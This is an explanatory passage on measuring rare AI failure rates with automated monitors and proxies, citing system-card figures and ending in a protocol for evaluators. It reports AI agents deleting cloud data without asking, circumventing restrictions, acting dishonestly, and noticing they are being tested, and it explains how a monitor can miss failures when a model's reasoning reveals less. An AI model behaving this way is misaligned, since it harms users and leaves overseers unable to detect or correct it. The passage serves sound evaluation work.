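Comparing the forecast with the failure rate measured after release is a good test of p(x) and of the simulation, but not of the grader, because the same grader measures both rates. If the grader misses half the failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the later measurement and still be half the true rate.

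Simulated conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a million of them are unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest sampling suspicious conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias, which is the weighted design Pinterest uses for images. This design suits logged conversations well because it requires knowing each conversation's chance of being reviewed, not the probability that a user would write it.

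Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across several models, forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before any other safeguards. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated the previous model on that model's own traffic and found that the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model because it had since changed the simulation.

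OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models as coding agents on 54,218 past tasks from the company's staff. Another model simulated the tools, and an automated monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

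The difference is too large to be chance, but it could partly be due to the monitor missing a larger share of Astra's failures. OpenAI judged these cases from the models' written reasoning, and it found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious failures and only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. OpenAI does not give the monitor's recall for either model on these tasks alongside the counts. Reviewers could estimate it by checking a random sample of the tasks the monitor did not flag.

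Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also reports results on deliberately difficult prompts in the same card, and warns that those error rates do not represent average use.

Anthropic has also reported that automated monitoring found restriction circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Turning these figures into failure rates again requires knowing the monitor's recall. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing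 greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A measured failure rate can inform this overall judgement but not replace it.

### A protocol for evaluators

A team that wants to use a proxy on a frontier model could combine these methods as follows.

1. Fix p(x) before the test, along with the definition of failure and the number of responses per prompt. The last choice can change a ranking. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled only a few responses, but to more requests after 1,000.
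2. Train the proxy on separate inputs and then freeze it. Keep a working copy of the whole pipeline, so that later measurements can test the forecast.
3. Give every input a positive chance of review, for example at least 1%, and record the chance for each one.
4. Choose the estimator according to how rare the failures are. If a pool of prompts will contain enough of them, use weighted random review. If not, use splitting with a graded severity score, keep each response with its prompt, and let the proxy screen moves only within a level.
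5. Audit the rejected inputs. Suppose a million inputs contain 100 failures, of which the proxy flags 95. A 1% chance of review for the others produces about 9,900 reviews, which will probably contain no failures. The 95% upper limit on missed failures is then about 300, so the team can only say that recall is above roughly 24%. Showing that it is above 50% would take about 31,000 such reviews without a failure.
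6. Test the whole procedure on a milder kind of failure that is common enough to measure directly. At a rate of 1%, plain sampling with 2,500 reviews finds about 25 failures and gives a relative standard error of 20%. A mismatch reveals a mistake in the procedure. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the rarest failures may come from quite different prompts.
7. Publish the proxy's recall with its confidence interval, the false positive rate, and the score, chance of review and verdict for every reviewed input. Other researchers can then recompute the failure rate and check whether a few heavily weighted failures account for most of it.
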